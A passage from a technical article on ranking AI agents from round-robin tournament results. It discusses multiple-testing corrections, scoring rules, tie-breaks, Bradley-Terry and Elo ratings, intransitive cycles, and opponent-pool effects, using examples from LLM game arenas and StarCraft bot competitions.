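
A simpler check is to split the games at random into two halves, rank the agents from each half, and see whether the rankings agree. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) did this for language models playing ten modern strategy board games. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. The average tau was 0.469, which means that, ignoring ties, the halves agreed on about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the game Splendor, tau was only 0.176. A ranking from half the games is noisier than one from all of them, but a tau this low suggests that the full Splendor ranking is also unreliable.

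### Testing many pairs at once

When two agents are equally strong, a 5% test gives a false alarm one time in 20, and a round robin involves many tests. If all six agents in the running example were identical, there would be a 54% chance that at least one of the 15 matches appeared to show a clear difference in strength.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 15 pairs, a match score must then be at least 2.94 standard errors from even to be significant, instead of 1.96. In the running example, 14 of the 15 matches pass easily, and #3 against #4 fails at both thresholds. At the stricter threshold, that match would need about 5,300 games for 80% power instead of 2,900.

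Bonferroni's correction matters more in a larger pool. In a round robin of 50 card-playing agents with 500 games per pair, Ananda Kumar looked at the 190 pairs among the top 20. In 26 of them, the lower-rated agent won clearly, meaning that the 95% interval for its win rate excluded 50%. If all 190 pairs had been equal, luck would have produced nine or ten clear results, about half of them in favour of the lower-rated agent. So most of the 26 are probably real, but a few may not be, and those can't be identified from the intervals alone. With the correction for 190 pairs, an agent would need to win about 58.2% of its 500 games for the result to count as clear, instead of 54.4%.

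An organiser needs the correction if they pick out the most surprising result in the table afterwards, but not if they look only at one particular match chosen before the games began.

### What tournaments do in practice

The table shows how small a difference in strength each match length can detect, assuming independent games and no draws. The last column is the true win rate the stronger agent needs for an 80% chance of a clear result, without correcting for multiple tests.

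| Tournament | Games per pair | Margin in an even match | Detectable win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game Arena, chess (maximum) | 40 | ±15.5 points | 72% |
| AIIDE StarCraft, 2015 | 90 | ±10.3 | 65% |
| *Alpha-Kitten*, qualifiers | 300 | ±5.7 | 58% |
| *Alpha-Kitten*, 50 agents | 500 | ±4.4 | 56% |
| Running example | 1,000 | ±3.1 | 54% |
| *Alpha-Kitten*, playoff | 2,000 | ±2.2 | 53% |

The StarCraft figures come from *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018). Ninety games are too few to separate two similar bots head to head, but with 22 entrants each bot played 1,890 games, which reduces the margin of error on its overall win rate to about 2 points. This is the relevant margin for a competition that ranks bots by overall win rate.

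*Alpha-Kitten* increased the number of games as the field narrowed. This is a sensible way to allocate games, because the agents that survive each stage tend to be closer in strength. The final 20 agents played 380,000 games, more than the 285,000 played in all five qualifiers combined.

Chess programmers play more games per pair because they want to detect tiny improvements. The testing site NCM plays every development build of Stockfish 20,000 times against one fixed older version (*Dev Builds » 20241208-1852*, 2024). Even without draws, that would give a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points.

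Few organisers seem to start from a power calculation. Game Arena plays at most 40 games per pair in chess and most of its other games, 80 in Four in a Row and the bargaining game, and 200 in poker. Plomecka and colleagues call the underlying targets "operational settings rather than statistically derived sample sizes". With language models, the budget often determines how many games are played. Poker accounted for 72.5% of Game Arena's spending on model calls, and at $35.51 a game, the 2,900 games needed to separate two models as close as #3 and #4 would cost about $103,000.

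## Turning wins, draws and losses into ranks

After the games, the organiser needs a rule for turning the win matrix into a ranking. In the running example, any sensible rule gives the same ranking because there were almost no draws and the head-to-head results agree with the totals. Many tournaments have more draws or less consistent results, and two reasonable rules can then put different agents first.

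### Four ways to count

The simplest rule counts wins and ignores draws, except perhaps to separate agents that finish level. Chess tournaments give half a point for a draw. Football leagues give three points for a win and one for a draw. Suppose agents A and B each play ten games against the same opponents:

| Rule | A (5 wins, 5 losses) | B (3 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
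| Wins only | 5 | 3 | A |
| Half a point per draw | 5 | 5.5 | B |
| Three for a win, one for a draw | 15 | 14 | A |

These rules differ only in whether a draw is worth nothing, half a win or a third of a win. B overtakes A when a draw is worth more than 0.4 of a win, since 3 + 5 × 0.4 = 5.

Half a point is the neutral value for a draw because it is midway between the scores for a win and a loss. When all agents play the same number of games, it gives the same order as wins minus losses (0 for A, +1 for B). Counting only wins gives an agent no more credit for drawing with a strong opponent than for losing, which is harsh in a game like draughts, where perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Football adopted the three-point rule to encourage attacking play, but that incentive can't change how a fixed agent plays. Half a point is therefore the natural default for a reference ranking, unless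 the agents' eventual users have a reason to value draws differently.

The three rules always give the same winner for a single match, because both sides have the same number of draws. They can give different rankings only when the organiser compares results against several opponents.

A fourth rule, which economists call the Copeland rule, gives one point for each match won, however narrowly. According to Sanver and Selçuk's *A characterization of the Copeland solution* (2010), Copeland proposed in 1951 to choose the candidate that beats the most rivals. Ananda Kumar gives an example of how this can differ from counting games. One agent wins two matches by 70% to 30% and loses two by 45% to 55%, so it wins 57.5% of its games but half its matches. Another wins three of its four matches by 52% to 48% and loses the fourth by the same margin, so it wins only 51% of its games.

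Ranking by games won and ranking by matches won also gave different orders in *Alpha-Kitten*'s own tournaments. In the round robin of 50 card-playing agents, the agent that won the most games (58.5%) came eighth by matches, with 38 wins and 11 losses. In the 20-agent playoff, it came second by games and ninth by matches. It won an average of 64.6% of the games in its eight playoff wins and 46.1% in its eleven losses. Switching between the two rules moved 23 of the 50 agents by at least two places.

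Each rule can produce a questionable ranking. Suppose A beats both B and C by 51 games to 49, and B beats C by 100 to 0. B comes first by total wins, with 149 to A's 102, even though A beat both opponents. A comes first by matches won, but luck could easily have reversed both of its victories. In the running example, if 27 of the 1,000 games between #3 and #4 had gone the other way, #4 would have taken third place by matches won, while #3 would still have led by 641 in total wins.

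Sanver and Selçuk prove a property of the Copeland rule that makes it easier to defend when the leader has lost a match. An agent reaches an opponent in one step if it beat that opponent, and in two if it instead beat someone who did. When no match is tied, an agent with the most match wins reaches every rival in at most two steps, so if a rival beat the leader, the leader beat someone who beat that rival. With k match wins in a pool of n agents, the leader's steps add up to 2(n − 1) − k, and no other agent can have a smaller sum.

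### Rubinstein's axioms

In 1980 the economist Ariel Rubinstein gave a more principled argument for counting wins. He considered tournaments in which each pair produces one result and nobody draws, and listed three properties that a ranking rule ought to have. Abdelmeged, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Side-Choosing Games to Create and Disseminate Knowledge*, state them as follows:

1. Anonymity: ranks don't depend on the participants' names.
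2. Positive responsiveness: if one of an agent's losses becomes a win, the agent moves ahead of everyone who was level with it.
3. Independence of irrelevant matches: the relative order of two agents doesn't depend on matches in which neither took part.

*Rankings for Bipartite Tournaments via Chain Editing* (2021) explains that ranking by number of wins is the only rule for round robins that has all three properties.

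Anonymity rules out favouring a champion or a famous laboratory and, less obviously, leaving tied agents in the order the spreadsheet lists them. Positive responsiveness rules out giving every agent the same rank, which would satisfy the other two axioms. It also rules out any rule that ignores some wins, such as counting only wins against the top half of the table. Independence rules out giving more credit for beating a strong opponent, because an opponent's strength depends on its matches against others.

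A three-agent tournament illustrates why the axioms lead to counting wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the table of results unchanged. A rule that ignores names must therefore rank all three equally, as counting wins does. If C's loss to B becomes a win, positive responsiveness puts C ahead of the other two. In larger pools, independence makes it possible to rearrange the other agents' results until a similar symmetry appears.

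The third axiom is the most open to dispute. *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods* (2015) compares several ranking methods, and only the plain score satisfies it. Anyone who thinks a win over the leader should count for more than a win over the bottom agent has to reject it. It is easiest to accept in a complete round robin, where any two agents have faced the same opponents apart from each other. When some pairs haven't met, ignoring the opponents' other results means ignoring how hard each agent's schedule was. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) shows that for comparison data in general, no method can satisfy both this independence axiom and a form of monotonicity, another natural requirement.

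Rubinstein's theorem assumes a single result per pair. When each pair plays 1,000 games, that result is the outcome of the match, so the theorem supports counting matches won but doesn't directly support adding up games. For that, Nitzan and Rubinstein proved a companion theorem in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*. In their setting, many voters each compare every pair of candidates, and ranking candidates by their total pairwise wins over all the voters is the only rule that satisfies a different set of axioms. If each complete round of a tournament is treated as one voter, this amounts to ranking agents by games won. Sanver and Selçuk credit Henriet (1985) with extending Rubinstein's result to allow draws.

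So the axioms don't determine which of the two agents in Ananda Kumar's example ranks higher. Someone who needs an agent to win as many games as possible against this pool should count games, while someone who wants the agent most likely to win a long match against an opponent drawn at random from the pool should count matches.

### Draws, ties and gaps that are too small

People use the word "tie" for three situations. The first is a drawn game, which neither agent won. The second is a tie in rank, where two agents have equal scores in the final table. This can happen even if no game was drawn. The third is when two agents' scores differ, but by too little to establish which agent is stronger.

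Exact ties are common when scores are small whole or half numbers. *Performance Rating Equilibrium* (Ismail, 2024) lists the scores from a 24-player chess round robin held in Palma de Mallorca in 1970, where 18 players had the same score as someone else. When each agent plays thousands of games, exact ties are rare, and small gaps between scores become the more important problem.

It is better to rank agents by their scores and report an interval for each rank, as described earlier, than to give equal ranks to any two agents whose gap is too small to be clear. The equal-rank rule can't always be applied consistently. Suppose three agents have totals of 560, 530 and 500, and only gaps above 45 are clear. The top two would have to share a rank, and so would the bottom two, which would make all three equal even though the top agent is clearly ahead of the bottom one.

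There are two usual ways to rank agents that tie exactly. If B and C tie behind A and ahead of D, league tables normally print the ranks as 1, 2, 2, 4. Statisticians prefer 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, which gives B and C the average of places 2 and 3. The ranks then still add up to 10, as they would without a tie, and some formulas for comparing rankings rely on that sum.

### Tie-breaks

Competitions that need a single winner separate tied agents with a second rule, most commonly the head-to-head result. If A and B have equal totals and A won their match, B must have made up exactly that difference against the other agents. The tie-break therefore gives extra weight to one match out of many. It may also fail to separate three tied agents, since each may have beaten one of the others.

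The Snakes AI competition's rule for programs with equal wins was to rank the one with more draws higher. If both have played the same number of games, that program also has fewer losses, so the rule gives the same order as half-point scoring. Neither final table in *Snakes AI Competition 2020 and 2021 Report* lists two programs with the same number of wins, so the organisers never had to use the rule.

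Ananda Kumar ranks agents by matches won and then by share of games won. In the playoff, two agents with 15 wins and 4 losses had shares of 52.6% and 52.5%. Each played 38,000 games, so the standard error of each share is about 0.26 percentage points, and their order is nearly random. In the 50-agent tournament, two agents each won 37 matches. One lost 12, while the other lost 11 and split one exactly in half. The agent with 12 losses took ninth place because it had won 56.1% of its games, while the other had won 54.6%. Counting the split match as half a point would have put the other agent ahead without a tie-break.

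Chess organisers often use the Sonneborn-Berger score. To calculate it, they add up the final scores of all the opponents a player beat, plus half the scores of those it drew with. Suppose four agents play one game per pair:

| Agent | Beat | Score | Sonneborn-Berger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| B | C, D | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C | D | 1 | 1 |
| D | A | 1 | 2 |

Sonneborn-Berger scores put A ahead of B, whom A beat. They also put D ahead of C, although C won their game, because D's only win was against A, one of the leaders. The method also breaks Rubinstein's third axiom, because the result of the game between A and B can change the relative order of C and D. If B had won that game, A's score would have been 1, and D's Sonneborn-Berger score would have fallen to 1, level with C's.

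Another common tie-break adds up the scores of all of a player's opponents, whether it beat them or not. It is useful when tied players have faced different opponents, as in Swiss tournaments, which pair players with similar scores. It can't break ties in a complete round robin, because every agent plays all the others. If all the agents' scores add up to T, the opponents of an agent with score s have T − s points in total, so agents with the same score also get the same tie-break value. In the table above, T is 6, so A's opponents have 4 points in total, and so do B's.

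If the order will serve as a reference ranking, it is usually best to leave tied agents tied. Any tie-break would penalise some evaluators for disagreeing with a distinction the scores don't support. If the study needs a strict order, the organiser can run more games among all the agents.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Many tournaments of AI agents publish ratings instead of points, and most of these come from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each agent i a strength θ(i) and predicts that i beats j with probability

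q(i, j) = e^θ(i) / [e^θ(i) + e^θ(j)]

The probability depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Equal strengths give each agent a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives the stronger agent 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The next section covers whether one number per agent can describe a set of results.

The strengths come from the method of maximum likelihood. For any proposed strengths, the likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the results that actually occurred. If w(i, j) is the number of games i won against j, then

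L = product over all pairs of q(i, j)^w(i, j) × q(j, i)^w(j, i)

Suppose A won three games against B and lost one. If the model gives A a 50% chance of winning each game, the likelihood of this result is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. A 75% chance gives 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.11, and no other probability gives a higher value. For a whole tournament, a program adjusts all the strengths together until the likelihood, L, is as large as possible.

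The Elo scale expresses the same model in other units. Multiplying θ by 400/ln 10, or about 174, gives ratings where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Adding a constant to every rating doesn't change any predictions, so the average is set by convention. Ananda Kumar sets it at 1,200, and Minn and colleagues set it at zero.

### Why the model can't change the order

When every pair plays the same number of games, Bradley-Terry ratings always put the agents in the same order as their total scores. The proof is short. Let m be the number of games per pair. Taking the logarithm of L and differentiating with respect to θ(i) gives

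sum over all opponents j of [w(i, j) − m × q(i, j)]

At the maximum this must be zero, so

sum of w(i, j) = m × sum of q(i, j)

In words, the best-fitting strengths predict exactly as many wins for each agent as it actually had.

Suppose the fit gives A a higher strength than B. The model then predicts more wins for A than for B against every other agent, and predicts that A will win more than half the games between the two. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's. Each agent's predicted total equals its actual total, so A won more games than B. By the same reasoning, agents with equal strengths have equal totals, so ranking by fitted strength gives the same order as ranking by wins.

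Apart from the number of games, the fit uses nothing but the totals. Two win matrices with the same totals produce the same ratings, even if the agents beat quite different opponents. What the model adds is spacing, as the running example shows. The ratings here have an average of zero and are rounded to the nearest 5:

| Agent | Total score | Lead over next agent | Rating | Lead in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
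| #1 | 4,470 | 659 | 380 | 145 |
| #2 | 3,811 | 1,099 | 235 | 200 |
| #3 | 2,712 | 694.5 | 35 | 120 |
| #4 | 2,017.5 | 537.5 | −85 | 95 |
| #5 | 1,480 | 970.5 | −180 | 205 |
| #6 | 509.5 | – | −385 | – |

Agent #1 leads #2 by fewer points than #3 leads #4, but by a wider rating margin. An agent that already wins nearly 90% of its games has few more wins to gain, so each extra win indicates a larger difference in strength.

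Sanver and Selçuk trace this result to Moon (1968), who showed that counting wins gives the same order as a maximum-likelihood method that Ernst Zermelo had published in 1929. In the tables in *Alpha-Kitten*, the order by Bradley-Terry rating matches the order by share of games won in both the playoff and the 50-agent tournament. Ismail looks for ratings that predict every player's score exactly, which is the condition in the proof. In the 1970 chess tournament, the three players who scored 15 points all receive a rating of 2,669, although their results against individual opponents differed. The winner, Bobby Fischer, scored 18.5 and receives 2,805.

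Bradley-Terry ratings and win rates can rank agents differently when some pairs play more games than others, because Bradley-Terry ratings, unlike win rates, account for the uneven schedule. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared ranking methods on two collections of human votes between language models. In one, each of 11 models had between 501 and 529 comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by win rate. In the other, each of 57 models had between 954 and 30,416 comparisons, and the correlation was 0.91.

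An organiser with a complete round robin can therefore rank the agents by adding up their scores. Fitting the model helps to predict win rates, place the agents on a wider scale or fill in for missing matches, but it doesn't independently confirm the order.

### Draws and clean sweeps

The basic model has no draws, so the usual solution is to count each one as half a win for both sides, as Ananda Kumar and Minn and colleagues do. The proof still works, with half-point totals in place of wins. But the ratings then follow half-point scoring, so an organiser who ranks by wins alone, or by three points for a win, may publish ratings that contradict the table. In the example of A and B at the start of this section, the ratings would favour B. This treatment also gives ten draws the same effect on the ratings as five wins and five losses. Some extensions of the model avoid this by giving draws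 their own probability.

A more serious problem arises when an agent wins every game. Its predicted total must equal its actual total, so the model would have to give it a 100% chance of beating everyone, which no finite rating can do. Raising the agent's rating always increases the likelihood, so the fitting program either reports an error or stops at some arbitrary large number. An agent that loses every game has the same problem in the other direction. Ismail notes that Arpad Elo, who designed the Elo system, had already pointed this out for chess performance ratings.

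In the coding tournament run by Minn and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost four matches and drew one, and that draw is enough to give it a finite rating of −4.55 on the θ scale. But they calculated their intervals by resampling the 50 matches with replacement, and about 36% of such samples would leave out the draw. In those samples Gemini has no points, so its rating has no lower limit.

A common remedy is to add a virtual draw, an imaginary drawn game, to every pair. Every agent then has at least half a point against each opponent, so all the ratings are finite. In a complete round robin the order stays the same, because every total rises by the same amount, but the size of the rating gaps can depend heavily on how many virtual draws are added. If A beats B by 40 games to 0, one virtual draw makes the score 40.5 to 0.5, and A leads by about 763 Elo points. Two virtual draws reduce the lead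 to 645, while a tenth of a draw raises it to 1,161. The 40 games show only that the gap is large, so anyone who publishes a rating for an unbeaten agent should state how many virtual draws they used.

### Ratings that depend on the order of the games

"Elo" is the name of a procedure as well as a scale. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, in *Elo Uncovered* (2024), describe the standard version, which updates both players' ratings after each game:

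new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected score is the win probability that the current ratings predict. K sets how far one game can move a rating, and chess organisations typically use 16 for masters and 32 for novices.

The final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1,400 with K = 32, and each wins one game. If A wins first, it rises to 1,416 and B falls to 1,384. A now has a predicted 54.6% chance of winning the next game, so it drops 17.5 points when it loses. A finishes at 1,398.5 and B at 1,401.5. Whichever agent wins the second game finishes with the higher rating.

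Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits human players because their strength changes. A fixed agent is as strong in its first game as in its last, so the extra weight only adds noise. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 games between two models and shuffled the results into different orders. The better model reliably got the higher rating when it won at least 60% of the games. When its win rate was close to 50%, a single order often put the wrong model ahead, and a larger K made this worse.

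Boubdir and colleagues also simulated three models, with A winning 54% of its games against B and B winning 51% against C. With K = 16, one ordering of the games gave ratings of 1,407 for A, 1,386 for B and 1,406 for C, which puts C above B. Averaged over 100 random orders, the ratings were 1,432, 1,393 and 1,375. They recommend averaging over at least 100 orders. When all the results are in, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is simpler, since its likelihood doesn't depend on the order of the games.

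### What counts as one result

All of these methods require deciding what counts as one result. In the bug-hiding tournament run by Minn and colleagues, a match between two agents has 30 turns, and in each turn one point goes to either the agent that wrote the task or the agent that reviews it. The official ranking treats each match as one result, so a 16–14 win counts the same as a 25–5 win. Minn and colleagues also fit a Bradley-Terry model to the individual turns.

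Ranking the agents by turns instead of matches changed the leader. GPT-5.5, running in the Codex harness, came first by matches, with eight wins, one draw and one loss, but fourth by turns. Claude Opus 4.8, running in mini-swe-agent, rose from second to first. Based on the published rates, Opus won 58% of its turns and GPT-5.5 won 55%. Opus won by wider margins, mainly because rivals failed to repair 27.3% of its tasks, compared with 11.3% of GPT-5.5's. The two rankings order 6 of the 55 pairs of agents differently (Kendall's tau = 0.782).

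The incomplete schedule also affected the ranking by turns. GPT-5.5 also competed in mini-swe-agent, where it won about 53.7% of its turns and came third, just ahead of the Codex version, which won 55%. The Codex version had played Gemini, the weakest agent in the field, and the mini-swe-agent version hadn't, so the rating model adjusted for the latter's harder schedule.

The choice of which turns to count affected the ranking more than the choice between turns and matches. Some agents couldn't produce a valid task for every turn, so 281 of the 1,500 turns went to the reviewer automatically. Minn and colleagues count these turns because they regard writing tasks as part of the ability they want to measure. When they fitted the model to only the 1,219 turns that had a task, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.382 with the ranking from all the turns (17 pairs in the opposite order) and 0.527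 with the match ranking (13 pairs).

Nemotron 3 Ultra moved furthest. It had produced only 7 of its 15 tasks, which gave it 80 automatic losses over ten matches. Leaving those out raised it from ninth place to third. However, nine of its ten successes as a task writer came from a single task, and the 95% interval for its rank runs from 1st to 10th place.

The changes at the top are also uncertain. When the model uses all the turns, each of the first seven agents has an interval from 1st to 8th or 9th place, so the results can't show whether Opus or GPT-5.5 is stronger, even under one fixed definition. More games might resolve that, but they wouldn't settle how to treat the automatic losses. Someone who wants an agent that can both write and review code should count them, while someone who needs only a reviewer should rank the agents on their reviewing turns alone. The organiser should make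 that choice before seeing which agent it favours.

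## Checking whether the results support a single order

Adding up scores or fitting a Bradley-Terry model turns any win matrix into an order, even when no order fits the results well. Before using the order as ground truth, an organiser can look for cycles, test whether one strength number per agent reproduces the match scores, and check whether different opponents would change the order. The running example has no cycles, but its match scores are far from what one number per agent predicts, and the order of its weaker agents depends on which other agents take part.

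### Counting cycles

In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Any order of the three contradicts at least one match. Cycles can be longer, but if no matches are tied, counting cycles of three is enough to detect them, because any pool with a longer cycle also contains a cycle of three.

A pool of n agents has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 trios. In a trio without a cycle, exactly one agent beat both of the others. An agent that won a matches did this in a(a − 1)/2 trios, so subtracting these from the total leaves the cycles. Some algebra turns the result into a formula from the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith:

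cycles of three = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ × (sum of squared match wins)

The six agents in the running example won 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 matches. The squares of these numbers add up to 55, so the number of cycles is 27.5 − 27.5 = 0. Six agents can have at most eight cycles, which happens when three of them win three matches each and the other three win two each.

Total scores can hide a cycle. Suppose A beats B by 900 games to 100, B beats C by 600 to 400, and C beats A by 550 to 450. Each agent won one match, so the formula gives 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 cycle. The totals are 1,350 for A, 950 for C and 700 for B, which suggest a clear order of A, C, B even though C beat A and B beat C.

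Without cycles or tied matches, every agent has a different number of match wins, so two agents with the same number are a quick sign of a cycle. In Ananda Kumar's playoff, for example, two agents each won 15 matches. The one that lost their head-to-head match must have beaten a third agent that the other lost to, so the playoff contained at least one cycle, although luck may have decided some of those matches.

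### Cycles that come from luck

Three equal agents can produce eight equally likely patterns of match results, and two of them are cycles. A quarter of trios of equal agents will therefore form cycles, and longer matches don't reduce that share. A cycle is good evidence against a single order only if each of its three match results is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tournaments between six equally strong agents would have five cycles on average, and only 2.2% would have none. The match scores in the running example make the absence of cycles even more secure, because the only match that could easily have gone the other way is #3 against #4, and reversing it would only swap two neighbours in the order.

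Zhou and colleagues drew an arrow from winner to loser for each game among their 20 language models, with no arrow for a draw, and counted the loops. Every pair played once per round robin, and the counts are averages over three round robins.

| Game | Loops | Models in the largest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 93 | 17 |
| Game with rules the models negotiated | 93 | 19 |
| Reversi | 79 | 17 |
| Noughts and crosses | 79 | 19 |
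| Chess | 8 | 6 |

Twenty equally strong players with no draws would produce 285 loops of three on average, plus any longer ones, so these counts don't show that the models have real rock-paper-scissors relationships. The low figure for chess may not show consistency either, because many of the games may have been draws, which add no arrows. The games were long, averaging about 152 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and some reached 299.

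A better test would be to check which cycles recur. Among equal players, a given trio has a 0.4% chance of forming the same cycle in all three round robins, so about four or five of the 1,140 trios would do so by luck. A much larger number would be evidence of real cycles.

Better evidence comes from other kinds of players. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that found non-transitive results, which no single order can explain, among Go programs and in records of human chess.

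Cycles can also come from the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines language models that compare other models' answers. If such a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a ranking based on comparisons with one fixed opponent depends on which opponent is chosen, so the paper proposes a round robin instead. This makes the ranking less dependent on a single comparison, but the judge's cycles still appear in the win matrix.

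### Testing one number per agent

Even without cycles, the match scores may not fit a single scale. The Bradley-Terry strengths of the six agents are roughly 4.41, 3.56, 2.40, 1.72, 1.18 and 0 on the natural-log scale, with #6 set at zero. Each cell below gives the percentage scored by the row's agent, followed by the model's prediction in brackets.

| Agent | vs #2 | vs #3 | vs #4 | vs #5 | vs #6 |
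|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 72.6 (70) | 83.7 (88) | 96.7 (94) | 96.5 (96) | 97.5 (99) |
| #2 | – | 66.8 (76) | 94.0 (86) | 96.5 (92) | 96.4 (97) |
| #3 | – | – | 52.6 (66) | 91.3 (77) | 77.8 (92) |
| #4 | – | – | – | 59.2 (63) | 85.9 (85) |
| #5 | – | – | – | – | 91.5 (76) |

The model predicts that #3 will score 66% against #4 and 92% against #6, but #3 scored only 53% and 78%. Against #5, it scored 14 points higher than predicted. With 1,000 games per match, luck would shift a score by only one or two points.

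A chi-squared test combines all 15 matches by dividing each match's squared error by the variance that luck would produce, then adding up the results. The sum is about 770. If the model were correct, it would be about 10, which is the 15 matches minus the five strengths that the fit can adjust.

A different formula for turning strengths into win rates wouldn't solve this. Agent #3 won 91.3% of its games against #5, and #5 scored 91.5% against #6. On any scale where a bigger gap in strength means a higher win rate, #3 should score at least 91.5% against #6, but it scored 77.8%. Bradley-Terry predicts an even higher win rate, about 99%, because it multiplies the odds of 10.5 to 1 and 10.8 to 1 to get about 113 to 1.

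The misfit doesn't change the reference ranking, because in a complete round robin the ratings put agents in the same order as their total scores whether or not the model is right. But it makes the ratings unreliable for predicting particular matches. Someone using the ratings to choose an agent to play against #6 would pick #3 over #5, although #5 did much better against #6.

How much this matters depends on how much data there is. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real games don't follow a Bradley-Terry model with fixed strengths, but that Elo and similar systems still predicted the next result better than more complex methods in several datasets, including chess, Go, tennis and StarCraft. A simple model can predict better when most pairs have met only a few times, because it has fewer quantities to estimate.

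*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) proposes a model that allows cycles by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of the win matrix. It notes that research on such models is still limited. An organiser who runs 1,000 games per pair doesn't need such a model, because the matrix already gives a good estimate of every win rate.

### One rating for several games

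A single rating is likely to fit worse when it covers several games. Game Arena's overall leaderboard combines ten games, and Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes one transitive strength per model. Two opponents' ratings differ by 235 Elo points on average within a single game, but by only 92 on the combined scale, because a model's strengths in some games offset its weaknesses in others.

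Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating in the first release (247.0 and 243.3). In their direct games at draughts, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action (a board game in which players try to connect all their pieces), Opus won 54, drew 1 and lost 13. Sol won all eight games of chess and 118 of 200 at poker. In bargaining, Sol won eight, drew 12 and lost two. The chess table, where Sol leads Opus by 442 points, is therefore a better guide than the overall rating for someone choosing a chess player.

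Combining games can create a cycle that doesn't appear in any single game. Suppose three models finish in the order A, B, C in one game, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third. Then A beats B in two of the three games, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two.

Misfit also makes a rating depend on how many games a model plays against each opponent. In a simulation, Plomecka and colleagues removed each model from the leaderboard and re-entered it, using a scheduler that stops lopsided matches early. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings because the scheduler gave them a larger share of games against opponents of similar strength, which pulled their ratings towards the middle. Luck wasn't the cause, since replacing the random results with their expected values changed no final rating by more than 2.5 points. A complete round robin avoids this problem if every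 pair plays the same number of games.

### Would other opponents change the order?

If one number per agent determined the win rates, a stronger agent would do better than a weaker one against every opponent, so their order would not depend on which opponents they faced. The organiser can test this by checking, for each pair, whether the lower-ranked agent did better than the higher-ranked one against any third agent.

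In 11 of the 15 pairs in the running example, the higher-ranked agent did at least as well as the lower-ranked one against each of the other four agents. If the observed win rates are correct, adding or removing copies of the six agents could not reverse the order of those pairs. The other four pairs are #3 and #4, #3 and #5, #4 and #5, and #5 and #6. As shown earlier, #4 overtakes #3 in a pool of only #3, #4 and #6.

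Adding eleven exact copies of #6 to the full pool can reverse the middle of the table without removing any agents.

| Agent | Wins against the other top five agents | Wins against each #6 | Total with one #6 | Total with twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #3 | 1,934 | 778 | 2,712 | 11,270 |
| #4 | 1,159 | 858 | 2,017 | 11,455 |
| #5 | 565 | 909 | 1,474 | 11,473 |

The three agents now finish in the opposite order, although #3 still beats both of the others and #4 still beats #5. The 18-win gap between #5 and #4 is too small to trust, but each additional copy widens it by 51 wins. Bradley-Terry ratings would reverse in the same way, because their order follows the win totals.

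Extra copies of an agent can reverse the ranking of even a very one-sided pair. Agent #5 won 909 of its 1,000 games against #6, but #6 won 222 games against #3, while #5 won 87. Adding eight copies of #3 would put #6 ahead of #5, by 2,279 wins to 2,170.

Lanctot and colleagues show that adding copies of an agent also distorts predictions. In their example, A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. Fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the three agents gives A a predicted 78% chance of beating C. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the fit depends mainly on the close matches against B.

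Real pools of agents contain near-copies. Developers re-enter updated versions of the same StarCraft bot year after year, and the 39 models on Game Arena come from only four companies.

The StarCraft bot IceBot14 shows how much a bot's score can depend on its opponents. It won the 2014 AIIDE competition, and Kim and colleagues later entered it in a round robin of 15 leading bots from 2012 to 2015. The bots played 9,450 games, 90 per pair. IceBot14 won 87% of its games against bots from its own year but only 47% against bots from other years.

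The 87% comes from games against the only two other 2014 bots in the pool. IceBot14 won 67% of its games against earlier bots and 27% against later ones. Much of that difference reflects general progress, because the bots on average won 74% against earlier entries and 25% against later ones. A single rating per bot can account for that progress. It less easily explains why IceBot14 did worse against older bots than against its two contemporaries, unless those two were unusually weak. Either way, a table of 2014 bots alone would have overstated how well IceBot14 did against StarCraft bots in general.

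Changing the pool doesn't always change the order much. Game Arena grew from 23 models to 39, and 15 of the original entries stayed the same throughout. Only 2 of the 105 pairs among those 15 changed order, and no model moved more than one place. The rating gaps were less stable. Opus 5's lead over Sol grew from 3.7 points to 26.4, although neither model had changed.

### Nash averaging and alpha-Rank

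Researchers have proposed several ranking methods that handle cycles or ignore copies. Whether copies should count depends on why they are in the pool. If twelve of the sixteen opponents an agent will face in practice play like #6, then #5 will win more games than #3, and the total score ranks them correctly. If one developer entered twelve versions of a program, the number of versions is unrelated to the opponents an agent will meet and shouldn't affect the ranking.

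Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, is designed for the second situation. It treats the win matrix as a game in its own right:

1. Two imaginary players each pick an agent without knowing the other's choice, and the match score between the two agents decides what each player earns.
2. The method finds a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of agents that no other choice can beat on average. If there are several, it takes the most evenly spread one.
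3. Each agent's rating is its expected score against that mixture.

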